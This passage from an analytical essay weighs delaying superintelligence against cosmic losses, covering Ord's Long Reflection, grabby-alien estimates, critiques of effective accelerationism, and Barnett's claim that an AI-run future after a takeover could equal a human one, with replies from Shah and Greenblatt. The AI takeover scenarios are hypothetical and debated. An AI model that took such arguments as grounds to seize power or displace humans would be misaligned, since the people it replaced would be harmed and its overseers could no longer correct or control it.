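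The proposal resembles the Long Reflection, Ord's name for a period in which humanity puts off irreversible choices and works out what it values. Ord wrote in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* that he sees the two ideas as parts of the same thing. He had always imagined the Long Reflection coming before superintelligence, and he would ideally let it last thousands of years. People could still adopt most new technologies during it. He is encouraged by the moral and philosophical progress of the last three thousand years, which a small number of people made, often in very difficult circumstances and without any formal plan.

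Ord and Dai disagree about how safe the waiting would be. Ord would deal with the immediate threats to humanity's survival before beginning to reflect. He expects most later traps to develop slowly enough for people to notice and avoid them. Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until much of the correction is complete. In its early stages, people might adopt bad values and stick with them, or become overconfident and end the delay too soon. He still favours the attempt, but says it may not succeed.

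## Cosmic resources lost by waiting

Ord would ideally let humanity reflect for thousands of years before building superintelligence. Meanwhile, the universe would keep expanding, and a few more galaxies would become permanently unreachable each year. Starlight would also go to waste, which is where Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" begins. Wiser values and safer technology can't recover any of this. The resulting argument for speed assumes only that more stars could support more good lives and that later AI means later settlement of space. It doesn't require such expansion to be the universe's purpose.

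### The affectable universe

*The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord 2021) proposes the term "affectable universe" for the part of the universe that something leaving Earth today could ever reach. Even light can't reach everything, because the space it has to cross keeps expanding. In the standard cosmological model, this expansion is accelerating, and the distances between groups of galaxies will eventually double every 12 billion years. Light that leaves Earth now will never reach a galaxy currently more than 16.5 billion light years away.

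About 20 billion galaxies are close enough for us to reach, which is less than 5% of those we can observe. Gravity binds the Milky Way to 54 nearby galaxies, so these will stay within reach. All the others will be out of reach in about 150 billion years.

The radius of the affectable universe shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportional loss of volume is three times the proportional loss of radius:

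3 × 1 ÷ 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰.

That is one part in 5.5 billion, which Ord rounds to one in 5 billion. In absolute terms, the loss is about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars a second.

Now compare it with a one-in-a-million improvement in the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe. If a good future is otherwise nearly certain, the improvement adds about a millionth of that future's value. The delay that would lose as much is

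10⁻⁶ ÷ (2 × 10⁻¹⁰) = 5,000 years.

A ten-year delay loses about 30 galaxies, which is one five-hundredth of what the tiny improvement in safety is worth. If the chance of a good future is only 80%, a delay would have to last 6,250 years before the loss equaled the gain in safety.

Losing galaxies therefore makes little difference to Bostrom's exchange rate between delay and risk. In a billion-year future, each year of delay loses a billionth of the available time, which is five times the fraction of galaxies it loses. Counting both losses reduces the delay that a one-percentage-point cut in risk can justify from 10 million years to about 8 million.

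Ord asks whether there is cause to rush and answers "Not really". Even after very long delays, his estimates leave much of the affectable universe within reach:

| Length of delay | Galaxies still within reach |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | 99.98% |
| 10 million years | 99.8% |
| 100 million years | 98% |
| 1 billion years | 80% |
| 10 billion years | 20% |
| 150 billion years | only the Milky Way and its 54 neighbours |

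The percentages lost by waiting are about the same for any spacecraft that travels at 2% of the speed of light or more. But the total within reach depends heavily on speed, because a craft at a tenth of the speed of light can reach only a thousandth of the volume reachable at the speed of light. If waiting led to spacecraft that were 1% faster, they could reach about 3% more, enough to make up for a delay of about 150 million years. A one-year delay would also make up for its losses if it improved what people do with each galaxy by one part in 5 billion.

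These conclusions could change if the cosmological model is wrong, and Ord stresses that cosmologists haven't settled it. If the expansion eventually stopped accelerating, light could reach any galaxy given enough time, and waiting would put none out of reach. If the expansion instead accelerated more strongly than the model assumes, it could tear apart galaxies, planets and finally atoms, which cosmologists call the Big Rip. Civilisation would then face a fixed deadline and lose more by waiting.

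### Unused starlight

A civilisation that mastered something like dropping matter into black holes for energy would lose little from the starlight that escaped before it arrived, even though this waste looks more urgent because it is happening now in every galaxy. Stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light, whereas dropping matter into a black hole can turn 5.7% of its mass into light.

Most of the starlight being emitted now will escape whatever we do, because even at the speed of light, settlers would need 30 billion years to get to half of the reachable galaxies. Starting a decade late would add ten years to that. Many stars will still be shining when the settlers arrive, because the smallest last for trillions of years.

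A civilisation may even benefit from saving energy for later. Erasing information takes less energy in colder surroundings, and the universe is cooling. In 500 billion years its background temperature should be about a trillionth of today's, so the same energy could in theory support a trillion times as much computation. Ord treats this as an upper limit, since hardware might not work in such cold, and notes that other researchers have questioned the idea. If the idea is even partly right, a civilisation would still have reason to secure galaxies early, but it would not need to use their energy soon.

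### If others are expanding too

Waiting would cost more if somebody else were about to take the galaxies. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, argue that somebody probably is. (This is the Hanson who worries about cultural drift.)

They begin with the puzzle that humans seem to have appeared strangely early. Intelligent life probably has to get through several very unlikely steps, and if there are n of them, the chance that a planet has completed them all rises with the nth power of the time available. With six steps, doubling the time makes success 64 times as likely. Since 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of about two thousand, most intelligent life ought to appear long after now.

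A deadline for new civilisations to evolve would explain why humanity appeared so early. Suppose some civilisations are "grabby", meaning that they spread in all directions at a steady speed, visibly change the space they occupy and prevent newcomers like us from evolving there. Once they have filled the universe, no newcomers can evolve, so any civilisation that sees no sign of them in the sky must have evolved early.

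Hanson and colleagues estimate the number of hard steps from the history of life on Earth. They estimate how often grabby civilisations appear by assuming that humanity's own date is typical of when they start. They infer that these civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light because we don't see any. A slowly expanding civilisation would usually look much larger than the full Moon long before it reached us, while a fast one would arrive soon after its light.

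On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand, they could meet a grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Even 30 million galaxies is about 0.15% of the 20 billion in the affectable universe, so nearly all the galaxies that move out of our reach would have gone to other civilisations anyway.

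We can estimate the loss from a delay with simple geometry. Suppose our frontier would meet a neighbour's in T years if we set out now and both moved at the same speed. If we set out d years late, the neighbour advances unopposed for d years, and the two sides then split the remaining gap equally. This reduces our territory's radius by a fraction d/(2T), and its volume by about three times that, or 3d/(2T).

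The table applies this to a ten-year delay. The meeting times come from two scenarios that Hanson and colleagues simulated: a sparse one with n = 6 and expansion at half the speed of light, and a crowded one with n = 12 and expansion at three-quarters of the speed of light.

| Time until the first meeting | Position in the simulation | Share of our volume lost |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 billion years | Sparse, 75th percentile | 7 parts in a billion |
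| 490 million years | Sparse, 25th percentile | 31 parts in a billion |
| 190 million years | Crowded, 25th percentile | 80 parts in a billion |
| 19 million years | Sparse, 1st percentile | 790 parts in a billion |
| 6 million years | Crowded, 1st percentile | 2,500 parts in a billion |

The expansion of space alone would lose two parts in a billion, so rivals do increase the loss from delay. But the loss from a decade's delay exceeds a one-in-a-million change in the chance of survival only in the last row, and the calculation exaggerates the loss by placing every neighbour as close as the nearest one. If the first meeting is 200 million years away, a fifty-year delay loses less than one part in 2 million. The model is also far too coarse to distinguish decades, since it treats anything that happens within the next ten million years as happening at about the present date.

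Aliens would occupy the galaxies we lost. If they would use a galaxy half as well as we would, losing it to them would forfeit only half its value. This doesn't help the case for delay, because aliens would also take over our share if we went extinct. That would halve the loss from extinction too, so the comparison between delay and risk would stay the same.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions whether expanding civilisations would be visible. If machines can spread quietly, an empty-looking sky is weaker evidence that no civilisation is approaching. Hanson and colleagues concede that they couldn't estimate the speed of expansion in that case. But in their model, speed affects only the distance to other civilisations and not the time until we meet them, so the times in the table should stay roughly the same. The assumption that humanity appeared at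 a typical date matters more, and it is hard to check because humanity is the only known example.

Looking at the sky would give us little warning of an expanding civilisation. Ord points out that we could not see one spreading at half the speed of light until it was halfway here. One travelling at nearly the speed of light would arrive almost as soon as we saw it.

### Moving all of history forward

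Delay might reduce the resources available and, if life keeps improving, could also mean fewer years at the highest level. In Ord's model, which treats value as the area under a curve, the loss of those years depends on whether delay also pushes back the end date.

Suppose humanity has five years left, worth 1, 2, 4, 7 and 10 units. The table shows what happens if every stage comes a year sooner or a year later.

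| | End date fixed | End moves with progress |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 10 = 24 | 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 10 = 24 |
| One year sooner | 2 + 4 + 7 + 10 + 10 = 33 | 2 + 4 + 7 + 10 = 23 |
| One year later | 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 = 15 | 1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 7 + 10 = 25 |

If the date of humanity's end is fixed, advancing progress by a year replaces a year worth 1 with a second year worth 10. If the end also comes a year sooner, people lose the year worth 1 and get nothing in return. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer song overall.

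Some events that could end civilisation, such as the death of the Sun or a large asteroid impact, would happen at a fixed date however fast civilisation develops. Others, such as nuclear war, resource exhaustion or stagnation under excessive bureaucracy, would probably come sooner if development were faster. Space expands at a rate that doesn't depend on human progress, so a delay does put some galaxies permanently out of reach, even if only a few.

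If AI and everything after it come ten years late, the curve of progress shifts by ten years, even if AI could pack a century of progress into a decade. The faster pace therefore does not make each year of delay a far greater loss. By contrast, Ord shows that the gain from a permanent change of pace could grow with the length of the future, if a society could always do in 100 years what would otherwise take 101 and the end date were fixed. He doubts that people can often cause such a change, because it would usually have happened later anyway. Farming, for instance, began independently in at least five parts of the world. A temporary pause in AI likewise postpones the faster pace without giving it up.

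### Replies to Ord

*A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* answers that most of the value should lie in futures where an outside event ends civilisation at a fixed time. A civilisation that survives until then has probably spread through space, governed itself wisely and lasted a long time. So even if self-inflicted endings are equally likely, we should act as though the end is fixed and hurry. The essay acknowledges that this argument fails if self-inflicted endings are, say, 15 times as likely and the other futures only ten times as valuable. Hurrying could also make a self-inflicted ending more likely.

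The conclusion is more defensible than the reasoning, which wrongly compares the total value of futures. Ord's formula shows that a longer future doesn't make a one-year advance more valuable. The gain depends on how good the future's last years are. If a civilisation spread across many galaxies is a million times as valuable per year as ours, a one-in-a-million chance that the end date is fixed is enough to make an advance worthwhile. Ord calls an argument of this type "a promising strategy" for saving the case for progress. But it gives longtermists only a weak reason to hurry. In a billion-year future spent almost entirely at its final level of value, a one-year advance is worth about a billionth of the total, so an extra one-in-a-billion risk of catastrophe would cancel it.

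Another reply is that skipping a year could also mean skipping that year's danger. Ord accepts that this could make an advance good even if all later dangers come sooner. At Stern's background hazard of 0.1% a year, avoiding one year's risk would be worth about a million years of a billion-year future. If true, this is a very strong reason to hurry, but it repeats the argument from state risk and does not depend on lost galaxies or a later start.

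Some people would rather speed up only the safer technologies, such as defences against pandemics. Ord is open to this but considers it a different proposal from advancing progress in general. If progress as a whole were harmful but some parts were good, the other parts would be worse than average, and there might be a case for delaying them. *A longtermist case for advancing technological progress* favours speeding up selected fields but concedes that discoveries in one field spill over into others. Early nuclear physicists, for example, learned only later that their work would lead to weapons that could destroy cities.

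Ord's calculations also assume that the present has positive value. Someone who thinks that the suffering in factory farms outweighs everything good about human life would gladly skip a year of the present, even if humanity ended a year sooner. A commenter on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework* objects that humans are not the only beings who matter, so value would remain after human extinction. Ord replies that his curve isn't meant to measure all the value in the universe.

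### What would make the loss large

In the first example of a ten-year delay, waiting raised the chance of a good future by one percentage point. Waiting was the worse choice only if it destroyed more than about 1.2% of that future's value.

Discounting can easily produce a loss of that size. At 1% a year, a ten-year delay loses nearly 10% of the value. But the same discount rate makes distant galaxies worthless, since even the Virgo cluster, the nearest large galaxy cluster, is 50 million light years away. People who discount at that rate have good reason to want AI's benefits for the next few generations, but no reason to care about the affectable universe. If progress shortens the future, Ord finds this defence of it troubling and describes it as "robbing tomorrow to pay for today".

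Assuming no discounting and value that accrues evenly until a fixed closing date, a ten-year delay loses as much as 1.2% of the total only if that date is within about 800 years. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years.

Rivals in space would have to be similarly close. By the formula above, our frontier would have to meet theirs in about 1,200 years. If both frontiers expanded at half the speed of light, the rivals would be about 1,200 light years away today, well inside the Milky Way. Even in Hanson and colleagues' crowded scenario, only one civilisation in a hundred meets a neighbour within 6 million years.

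## The thermodynamic argument for acceleration

Effective accelerationists treat the spread of life and intelligence as a goal in itself, so their case for speed doesn't depend on the few galaxies that a delay would put out of reach. The movement's name, usually shortened to e/acc, is a play on effective altruism. According to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis, the movement began on Twitter in May 2022, when a user called Beff Jezos announced it. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), Jezos recalls that the founders met in online audio chats and bonded over their dislike of effective altruists, AI safety and people who "seek to control our lives". Forbes revealed in December 2023 that Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and had since founded Extropic, which designs AI hardware.

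Beff Jezos and bayeslord (the pseudonym of another founder) set out the movement's philosophy in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* (2022). Their argument starts with physics. When a source of energy keeps acting on a collection of particles, the particles tend to rearrange themselves so that they absorb more of the energy and turn it into waste heat. Free energy is energy that can still do useful work, such as the energy in sunlight or food. Using it up raises entropy, which is roughly a measure of disorder.

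Verdon and bayeslord see reproduction and evolution as results of the same tendency, because living things are good at finding free energy and two organisms can use up more of it than one. They see intelligence as another result, because it helps organisms find resources. Companies and states, in their view, are like larger organisms made of many people, and capitalism is a form of intelligence because markets move resources towards the most useful of them.

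Effective accelerationists conclude that physics favours ever larger and cleverer civilisations. They aim to follow this "will of the universe" by hastening growth and letting competition, not governments, decide its direction. They do not insist that the resulting civilisations be human, since the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

### What the physics shows

The claim about matter comes from Jeremy England, who developed a theory called dissipative adaptation while he was a physicist at MIT. He built on a 1999 result by Gavin Crooks, which compares the chance that a process happens with the chance that it runs backwards. Suppose a billiard ball rolls to a stop and slightly warms the cloth. In principle, the jostling atoms of the cloth could all happen to push the ball back the way it came. Crooks's result is

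P(reverse) ÷ P(forward) = e^(−Q/kT),

where Q is the heat released, T is the temperature of the surroundings and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. (Strictly, P(reverse) is the chance of retracing the path after reversing every particle's velocity.) For a shot with two joules of energy at room temperature, Q/kT is about 5 × 10²⁰, so nobody will ever see the ball roll back. The more heat a process releases, the harder it is to undo.

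England and his colleagues used this to compare two outcomes, B and C, that might follow from the same starting point. In words, their equation is

ln(P(B) ÷ P(C)) = equilibrium term + accessibility term + dissipation term.

The equilibrium term depends on which outcome would be more common if no outside energy arrived. The accessibility term depends on how easily the system can pass between its starting point and each outcome. The dissipation term favours B if the system reliably absorbs more work, and turns more of it into heat, on the way to B than to C. All else equal, the outcome that involves more dissipation is exponentially more likely.

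This holds for a system, such as a dish of algae under a lamp, that exchanges heat with its surroundings at a steady temperature while an outside source supplies energy. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, finds no mistake in the derivation but points out that the universe as a whole is not such a system, because as far as anyone knows nothing outside it supplies energy. No one can calculate the other two terms for something as complicated as a planet either, and they may well outweigh dissipation. Mercury is lifeless, although it receives roughly as much sunlight in total as Earth.

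England himself warned in a 2015 article, *Dissipative adaptation in driven self-assembly*, that a system that has absorbed a lot of energy in the past may not be able to keep doing so. A musical note can set a goblet vibrating, but it can also leave "a pile of broken shards". He concluded that we can't generally assume that dissipation must keep increasing. The article predates e/acc by seven years, but it contradicts the universal law that Verdon and bayeslord's argument requires. In 2017, England published two studies supporting his theory. The Penn Program in Environmental Humanities' *Fuel Cuts, Part 2* calls them experiments, but both were computer simulations of simple systems.

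Life also probably makes little difference to how fast a planet produces entropy. In an interview with Lex Fridman (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), Verdon says that people are "far more efficient at producing heat" than a rock of similar mass. But a resting person gives off about 100 watts of heat, and a dark 70-kilogram boulder in full midday sun turns about the same amount of sunlight into heat. Burning fuel adds about 2,000 watts per person, but humanity's total energy use, about 20 trillion watts, is about a six-thousandth of the sunlight that Earth would turn into heat without us.

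### Black holes produce far more entropy

If the universe favoured whatever produces the most entropy, it would favour black holes over civilisations. The LessWrong essay cites a 2010 survey of the entropy in the observable universe by the astronomers Chas Egan and Charles Lineweaver. In units of Boltzmann's constant, the cosmic event horizon (the boundary beyond which nothing happening now can ever affect us) has an entropy of about 10¹²², the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies about 10¹⁰³, and all the stars together only about 10⁷⁸.

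The largest figure is easy to check. A horizon's entropy is a quarter of its area, measured in squares one Planck length (about 10⁻³⁵ metres) wide. Ord puts the limit of the affectable universe at 16.5 billion light years, and a horizon with that radius has an entropy of about 3 × 10¹²².

A black hole as heavy as the Sun has an entropy of about 10⁷⁷ by the same formula, and a black hole's entropy grows with the square of its mass. The table compares the 10⁷⁷ figure with the entropy a civilisation could produce from the Sun's light if it released all its waste heat at the temperature of deep space.

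| Use of the Sun | Entropy produced |
|---|---|
| A civilisation uses all its light for ten billion years | 3 × 10⁶⁶ |
| It becomes a black hole | 10⁷⁷ |
| It falls into the black hole at the centre of the Milky Way | 9 × 10⁸³ |

Turning the Sun into a black hole would therefore produce about 30 billion times as much entropy as ten billion years of civilisation.

In a comment on the essay, its author imagines a civilisation that uses the whole output of the Milky Way and prevents two black holes, each three times as heavy as the Sun, from merging near an inhabited system. The author estimates that this would prevent more entropy than the civilisation produces in three trillion years, which looks too high. If the galaxy emits 10³⁷ watts, the figure is about 200 billion years. That is still some fifteen times the age of the universe, so a being that cared only about increasing entropy would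 let the black holes merge.

Accelerationists can reply that entropy was never the goal. Verdon and bayeslord also wrote about preserving and replicating life, and Verdon has since made his measure of progress more explicit. In *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a mid-2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Verdon said he wants to maximise the free energy that civilisation captures and uses to sustain itself and grow. He measures this on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilisations by how much energy they use.

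This answers the objection about black holes, since a black hole sustains nobody. But it also removes the argument's supposed support from physics. England's equation concerns dissipation, and matter can dissipate energy without supporting a civilisation. Someone who wants civilisation to capture more energy therefore needs another reason.

### From a tendency to a duty

Even if physics showed that civilisations tend to grow, it would not follow that people ought to help them grow. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts about what is the case cannot by themselves establish what ought to be. In an example from Epoché Magazine (2021), a rabbit is strolling about, but we can't infer from this that it should be. Similarly, for most of history roughly half of all children died before they grew up, and parents were right to fight that tendency.

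Verdon replied to this objection on Twitter that thermodynamics does tell us what ought to be, if "ought" means what is probable. He admitted he was deliberately mixing two definitions. His more serious point was that people get their values from their culture, and cultures compete, so the values that survive will be those that help their holders grow. But even if those values do become common, that doesn't show they are right. The same reasoning would have justified slavery if a slave-owning empire had conquered the world.

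An accelerationist could drop the derivation and hold that capturing energy is good in itself. Verdon defends this to Hsu by arguing that pleasure and pain are unreliable signals of whether an organism is likely to survive, so we should measure survival directly. He worries that a society devoted to pleasure would end up with drugs, slot machines and mindless videos. Many people who care about well-being share that worry. But if pain mattered only as a warning of danger, a lifetime of harmless migraines would not be bad. On that view, two civilisations that used the same amount of energy and lasted equally long would also be equally good, even if everyone in one of them was miserable.

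Verdon's measure also gives little reason to hurry. Bostrom's comparison in "Astronomical Waste" applies to energy as well as lives. If civilisation has a billion years ahead of it, the energy lost in a ten-year delay matters less than a tiny extra risk that no civilisation survives.

Verdon sometimes describes his goal as making civilisation last as long as possible. By that standard, delay is harmful only if it shortens civilisation's life. He argues that it might, because a society that stopped advancing could not protect itself from asteroids. This is the argument from state risk, but natural risks are far too small to justify making the AI transition even slightly more dangerous.

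His measure removes one of the longtermist's main reasons for caution. If an AI system wiped out humanity and then spread across the galaxy, it could capture as much energy as our descendants would have. Only a catastrophe that left no expanding civilisation behind would count as a great loss. Verdon and bayeslord expect unconscious minds to lose out in competition, so they do not worry that such machines might lack consciousness. They give no evidence for this expectation. Thermodynamics also cannot settle the moral question of whether conscious successors would be worth as much as humans.

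### If growth will happen anyway

According to *What are some good critiques of e/acc*, a discussion on the EA Forum, accelerationists tend to answer the is-ought objection by saying that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. Verdon similarly tells Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and that people don't have the power to stop it.

If that were true, nobody would need to speed it up or fear a movement to slow it down. Yet Verdon greatly fears such a movement. His worst fear is a world government that takes over the leading laboratories, denies everyone else access to AI and uses its own system to manipulate the public. He also thinks that people who dwell on disaster make it more likely, which he calls "hyperstition". Both views assume that human choices can change the outcome.

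He could make the more modest claim that growth is likely in the long run, but that people can bring it forward, hold it back or occasionally wreck it. That is plausible, and it would mean that accelerationists can make a difference. But the same would be true of people who want to slow down for safety, so the two sides would have to argue about which choice leads to the better future, and the tendency towards growth doesn't help to decide that.

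Verdon's slogan "accelerate or die" is instead about competition. He says that when people, companies or countries stand still, they lose ground to those that keep moving, and their ideas and genes eventually disappear. Like the argument about less careful developers, this gives each competitor a reason not to fall behind, but it isn't an argument against a slowdown that includes all of them.

### Competition without the physics

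Many supporters of e/acc don't rely on the thermodynamic argument. *What is up with e/acc*, a LessWrong post, says that most of them simply like new technology and expect it to make lives longer and better. They think a rogue AI is so unlikely that banning AI would be like banning penicillin. A comment on *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* suggests that they and their critics mainly disagree about whether markets will steer AI towards good ends without outside control.

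Verdon and bayeslord argue for competition using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, according to which a population's average fitness rises faster when fitness varies more within it. Suppose half of an economy's firms grow by 2% a year and the other half, equal in size at first, by 6%. Average growth starts at 4% and rises by about 0.04 percentage points a year as the faster firms take a larger share. If every firm grew by 4%, no firm would gain share and the average would not rise. Verdon and bayeslord therefore want many different approaches to AI, business and government, and they think regulation that makes everyone alike slows progress.

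They add that central planners work with crude models of systems too complex to predict, and that information gets lost on its way up a hierarchy. A hierarchy is also fragile, because anyone who corrupts the people at the top controls everything below them. Verdon told Hsu that he considers Amodei a good person but fears that power-seekers could take a company like Anthropic away from him.

This case deserves much more weight from longtermists than the thermodynamic one. Nobody yet knows which approach to AI is safest, which values are best or which institutions will cope. If an authority imposes one approach on everyone, the whole future depends on that choice, whereas several independent groups can try different approaches and copy whatever works. If the authority is wrong or corrupt and its decisions become locked in, a slowdown that relies on that authority could end in an existential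 catastrophe even if it prevented every accident.

But variety is useful only if failures stay small enough for others to learn from. When a new restaurant fails, its customers eat elsewhere. If ten groups each try a different way of building superintelligence, and each way has an independent 1% chance of killing everyone, the combined risk is about 10%, and nobody would survive to learn from the failure. Fisher's theorem describes how successful variants spread through a population that continues to exist, so it gives no reason to think that selection would prevent a variant from destroying the whole population.

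Hsu put a version of this to Verdon, suggesting that his critics would accept as much variety as possible if someone reduced the risk of the very worst outcomes. Verdon replied that this trade isn't possible, because rare and unpredictable events also produce the great discoveries. That claim is too sweeping, since governments confine the smallpox virus to two laboratories and virology has still made enormous progress. Separating dangerous uses from beneficial ones would be harder with AI, because the same model may be able to cure diseases and design weapons, but the difficulty depends on the technology and not on a general law about variety.

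### Speed and decentralisation

Verdon told Hsu that the greatest danger is a huge gap in AI capabilities, which would let one company or country predict and dominate the rest. He wants powerful AI spread widely, through open-source models and machines that individuals own, and has called for a "Second Amendment for AI compute". He founded a hardware company, so he has a commercial interest in people buying more hardware. He rejects comparing AI to nuclear weapons, arguing that intelligence mostly creates order and that people can use better AI to defend themselves against its misuse.

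Acceleration does not reliably produce that kind of world. AI has advanced quickly in recent years with little central control, yet Verdon complained in 2026 that Anthropic seemed close to creating a dominant AI. Training the best models takes so much computing power that only a few organisations can afford it. If the gap is the greatest danger, slowing the leader could reduce it. For example, a limit on the largest training runs would restrain the richest companies first and give smaller ones time to catch up.

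Verdon would answer that someone has to enforce the limit, and he expects any institution strong enough to enforce it to attract people who want to rule. He also thinks the United States and China would both secretly break an agreement to pause. But his fear of central control counts mainly against a long worldwide ban, which would need far more intrusive policing than a short slowdown.

Verdon said in 2026 that he used to favour "pure decentralization" of control but now thinks some balance is important. He argues that those at the top should make only a few simple decisions, as the Federal Reserve does when it sets an interest rate, because so little information reaches them. A cap on computing power could be such a decision, though Verdon doesn't propose one. He thinks none of the current proposals for regulation has the right scope, and he would prefer no regulation until people understand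 how the technology really works.

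## The argument that AI successors would be worth as much as human ones

Effective accelerationists welcome machine successors because they value the capture of energy. Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI on the EA Forum, reaches a related view on utilitarian grounds, arguing that a civilisation of AI systems with their own goals might be worth as much as a human one. If he is right, an AI takeover would not destroy most of the future's value, and longtermists would have much less reason to wait for safer AI.

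In the comments on *A reflection on the posts I have written*, Barnett calls human extinction a "devastating tragedy" for the people who would die. But he claims the loss would not be astronomical in the sense of Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste".

### From asteroids to AI

The usual case for delay begins with Bostrom's point that a small reduction in existential risk is worth a long wait. Its supporters add that AI poses such a risk and that more time for safety research would reduce it. Barnett (2024), in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, objects that Bostrom's point does not automatically apply to AI. A giant asteroid could leave a universe without any complex life, whereas AI systems that replaced humanity would probably build a civilisation and spread through space. How bad a takeover would be therefore depends on how valuable the AI civilisation would be.

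Barnett argues that even a "paperclip maximiser", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips, might be conscious and enjoy its work. He thinks many people have this kind of AI in mind when they assume that AI successors would be worth almost nothing. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. This suggests that consciousness arises fairly readily in complex minds. Most theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, which a computer could do too.

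Barnett also considers the view of some utilitarians that what matters is whether beings get what they want, even if those beings are not conscious. An AI's desire for a paperclip seems to him no less worthy than a person's desire for a luxury watch.

Finally, Barnett doubts that human values are better than AI values by utilitarian standards. AI systems learn from human writing, so they would probably absorb human moral concepts rather than random goals. Few humans are utilitarians, and apart from having children, people bring conscious beings into existence mainly to use them, for example as meat. He expects that people who controlled advanced AI would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families.

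He concludes that an impartial utilitarian can't tell whether an AI-run future would be better or worse than a human-run one, so delaying AI to align it with human preferences may be roughly neutral. He grants that someone could make a utilitarian case for delay by showing that AI systems would lack consciousness or cause immense suffering. But he thinks supporters of delay rarely make that case, and he suspects that many of them really want to preserve the human species for its own sake.

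Barnett also denies that delay should be the default when the evidence is inconclusive. He argues that if nobody knows whose values would be better, ignorance supports acceleration as much as delay. Waiting could do lasting harm by entrenching human values worse than the ones AI systems would have had. He doesn't think a 51% chance that delay is better would justify a pause, because the next piece of analysis could easily reverse that estimate.

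### Reasons about the future and reasons about the present

Most of this argument only removes a reason to wait, but Barnett also gives some longtermist reasons to hurry. One is that AI systems could far outnumber humans, and a huge population with modest lives may have more total well-being than a small, very rich one. Another is that enforcing a pause could leave the state more coercive.

His stronger reasons concern people alive today. He expects advanced AI to make them much richer and extend their lives, and says that setting medicine back ten years could contribute to around a billion early deaths. (The earlier estimate, from Bostrom's figures, was 620 million.) He thinks delay is probably harmful for existing people if the risk of extinction is below about one in three.

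That threshold comes from Jones's economic models and assumes that γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, is 1. If γ is 2 or more, the acceptable risk in the models is much lower unless AI also lowers death rates. Barnett accepts that a brief pause would benefit existing people if it made AI much safer, but he doubts that it would.

### From zero to half

Let a be the value of an AI-run future as a share of the value of a human-run one. If a delay lowers the chance of an AI takeover by r, it raises the expected value of the future by

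r × (1 − a),

before subtracting whatever the delay costs.

The table uses the earlier example in which a ten-year delay raises the chance of a good human-run future from 80% to 81%. It assumes that an AI takeover is the only alternative and gives a human-run future a value of 100.

| Value of an AI-run future | Expected value without delay | Expected value with delay | Share of value the delay could destroy and still break even |
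|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 81 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 90 | 90.5 | 0.55% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 120 | 104 | 103.8 | none |

Valuing an AI-run future at half as much as a human-run one, rather than at zero, cuts the benefit of the delay from one point to half a point. This matters when delay has other large drawbacks. For example, the doubtful advocate of a democratic lead needed a delay to raise the chance of avoiding a takeover from 80% to just over 81%. If an AI-run future is worth half as much, the delay has to raise that chance to just over 82%, about twice the improvement.

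If lost time is the only drawback of delay, halving the benefit makes no practical difference. In a billion-year future, 0.55% of the value still outweighs a delay of five million years. A ten-year delay that lowers risk by one percentage point would only break even if an AI-run future were worth about 99.9999% as much as a human-run one.

If every possible life counts equally, the deaths of people now alive don't change the result either. Even with its benefit halved, a one-point gain is worth about 8,000 times as many lives as would be lost in a ten-year delay, instead of 16,000 times. Barnett's conclusion therefore requires either that an AI-run future have an expected value almost equal to or higher than that of a human-run one, or that people now alive have special moral weight. Being unsure which future would be better doesn't show that their expected values are equal. Barnett does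 give existing people extra weight, so his overall case for speed is only partly longtermist.

### Would AI systems value the right things?

Rohin Shah, who works on alignment, answers Barnett in the comments on *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. He argues that anyone who already has values should expect to lose if those values were redrawn at random. Suppose a million sets of values are compatible with humanity's moral concepts, and humans hold a thousand of them, including Shah's. An AI aligned with humans gives each of the thousand equal weight, so Shah's values get 1/1,000 of the weight.

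An unaligned AI holds S of the million, chosen at random. The chance that Shah's values are among them is S/1,000,000, and if they are, they get a weight of 1/S. Their expected weight is therefore 1/1,000,000 whatever S is, a thousandth of what it would be under an aligned AI.

Barnett replies that each new human generation also revises its values to some extent. Utilitarianism hardly existed 500 years ago, so a utilitarian who fears AI for this reason should fear future people too. Shah worries a little about future people, but he expects to have much more in common with them than with an AI.

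Barnett also rejects the lottery as a model of utilitarianism. He compares the wish to create happy lives to building pyramids, an idea simple enough for many civilisations to think of. Shah suspects that people become utilitarians partly because they feel pleasure and pain and have empathy, which AI systems may lack. Neither has evidence about the goals of an AI that could take over. Training on human writing makes random values less likely, but Barnett grants that an AI could learn human moral concepts without adopting human preferences. An AI willing to seize power from everyone is also unlikely to be typical of AIs trained this way.

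Ryan Greenblatt, another commenter who works in the field, disagrees with Barnett about where value will come from. He expects nearly all of it to come from people or AI systems that deliberately use resources to create good lives, and very little from ordinary production and consumption. If computing power used this way produced 100 times as much value as it would in any other use, devoting 1% of resources to it would produce about as much value as the other 99%.

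A human-run future could then be very good even if most people were selfish. In Greenblatt's example, 90% of wealth belongs to people who compete for status by buying things like land on Earth, and the altruists with the other 10% can buy computing power cheaply. He expects thoughtful humans to converge on views like his after long reflection, and is less hopeful about AI systems.

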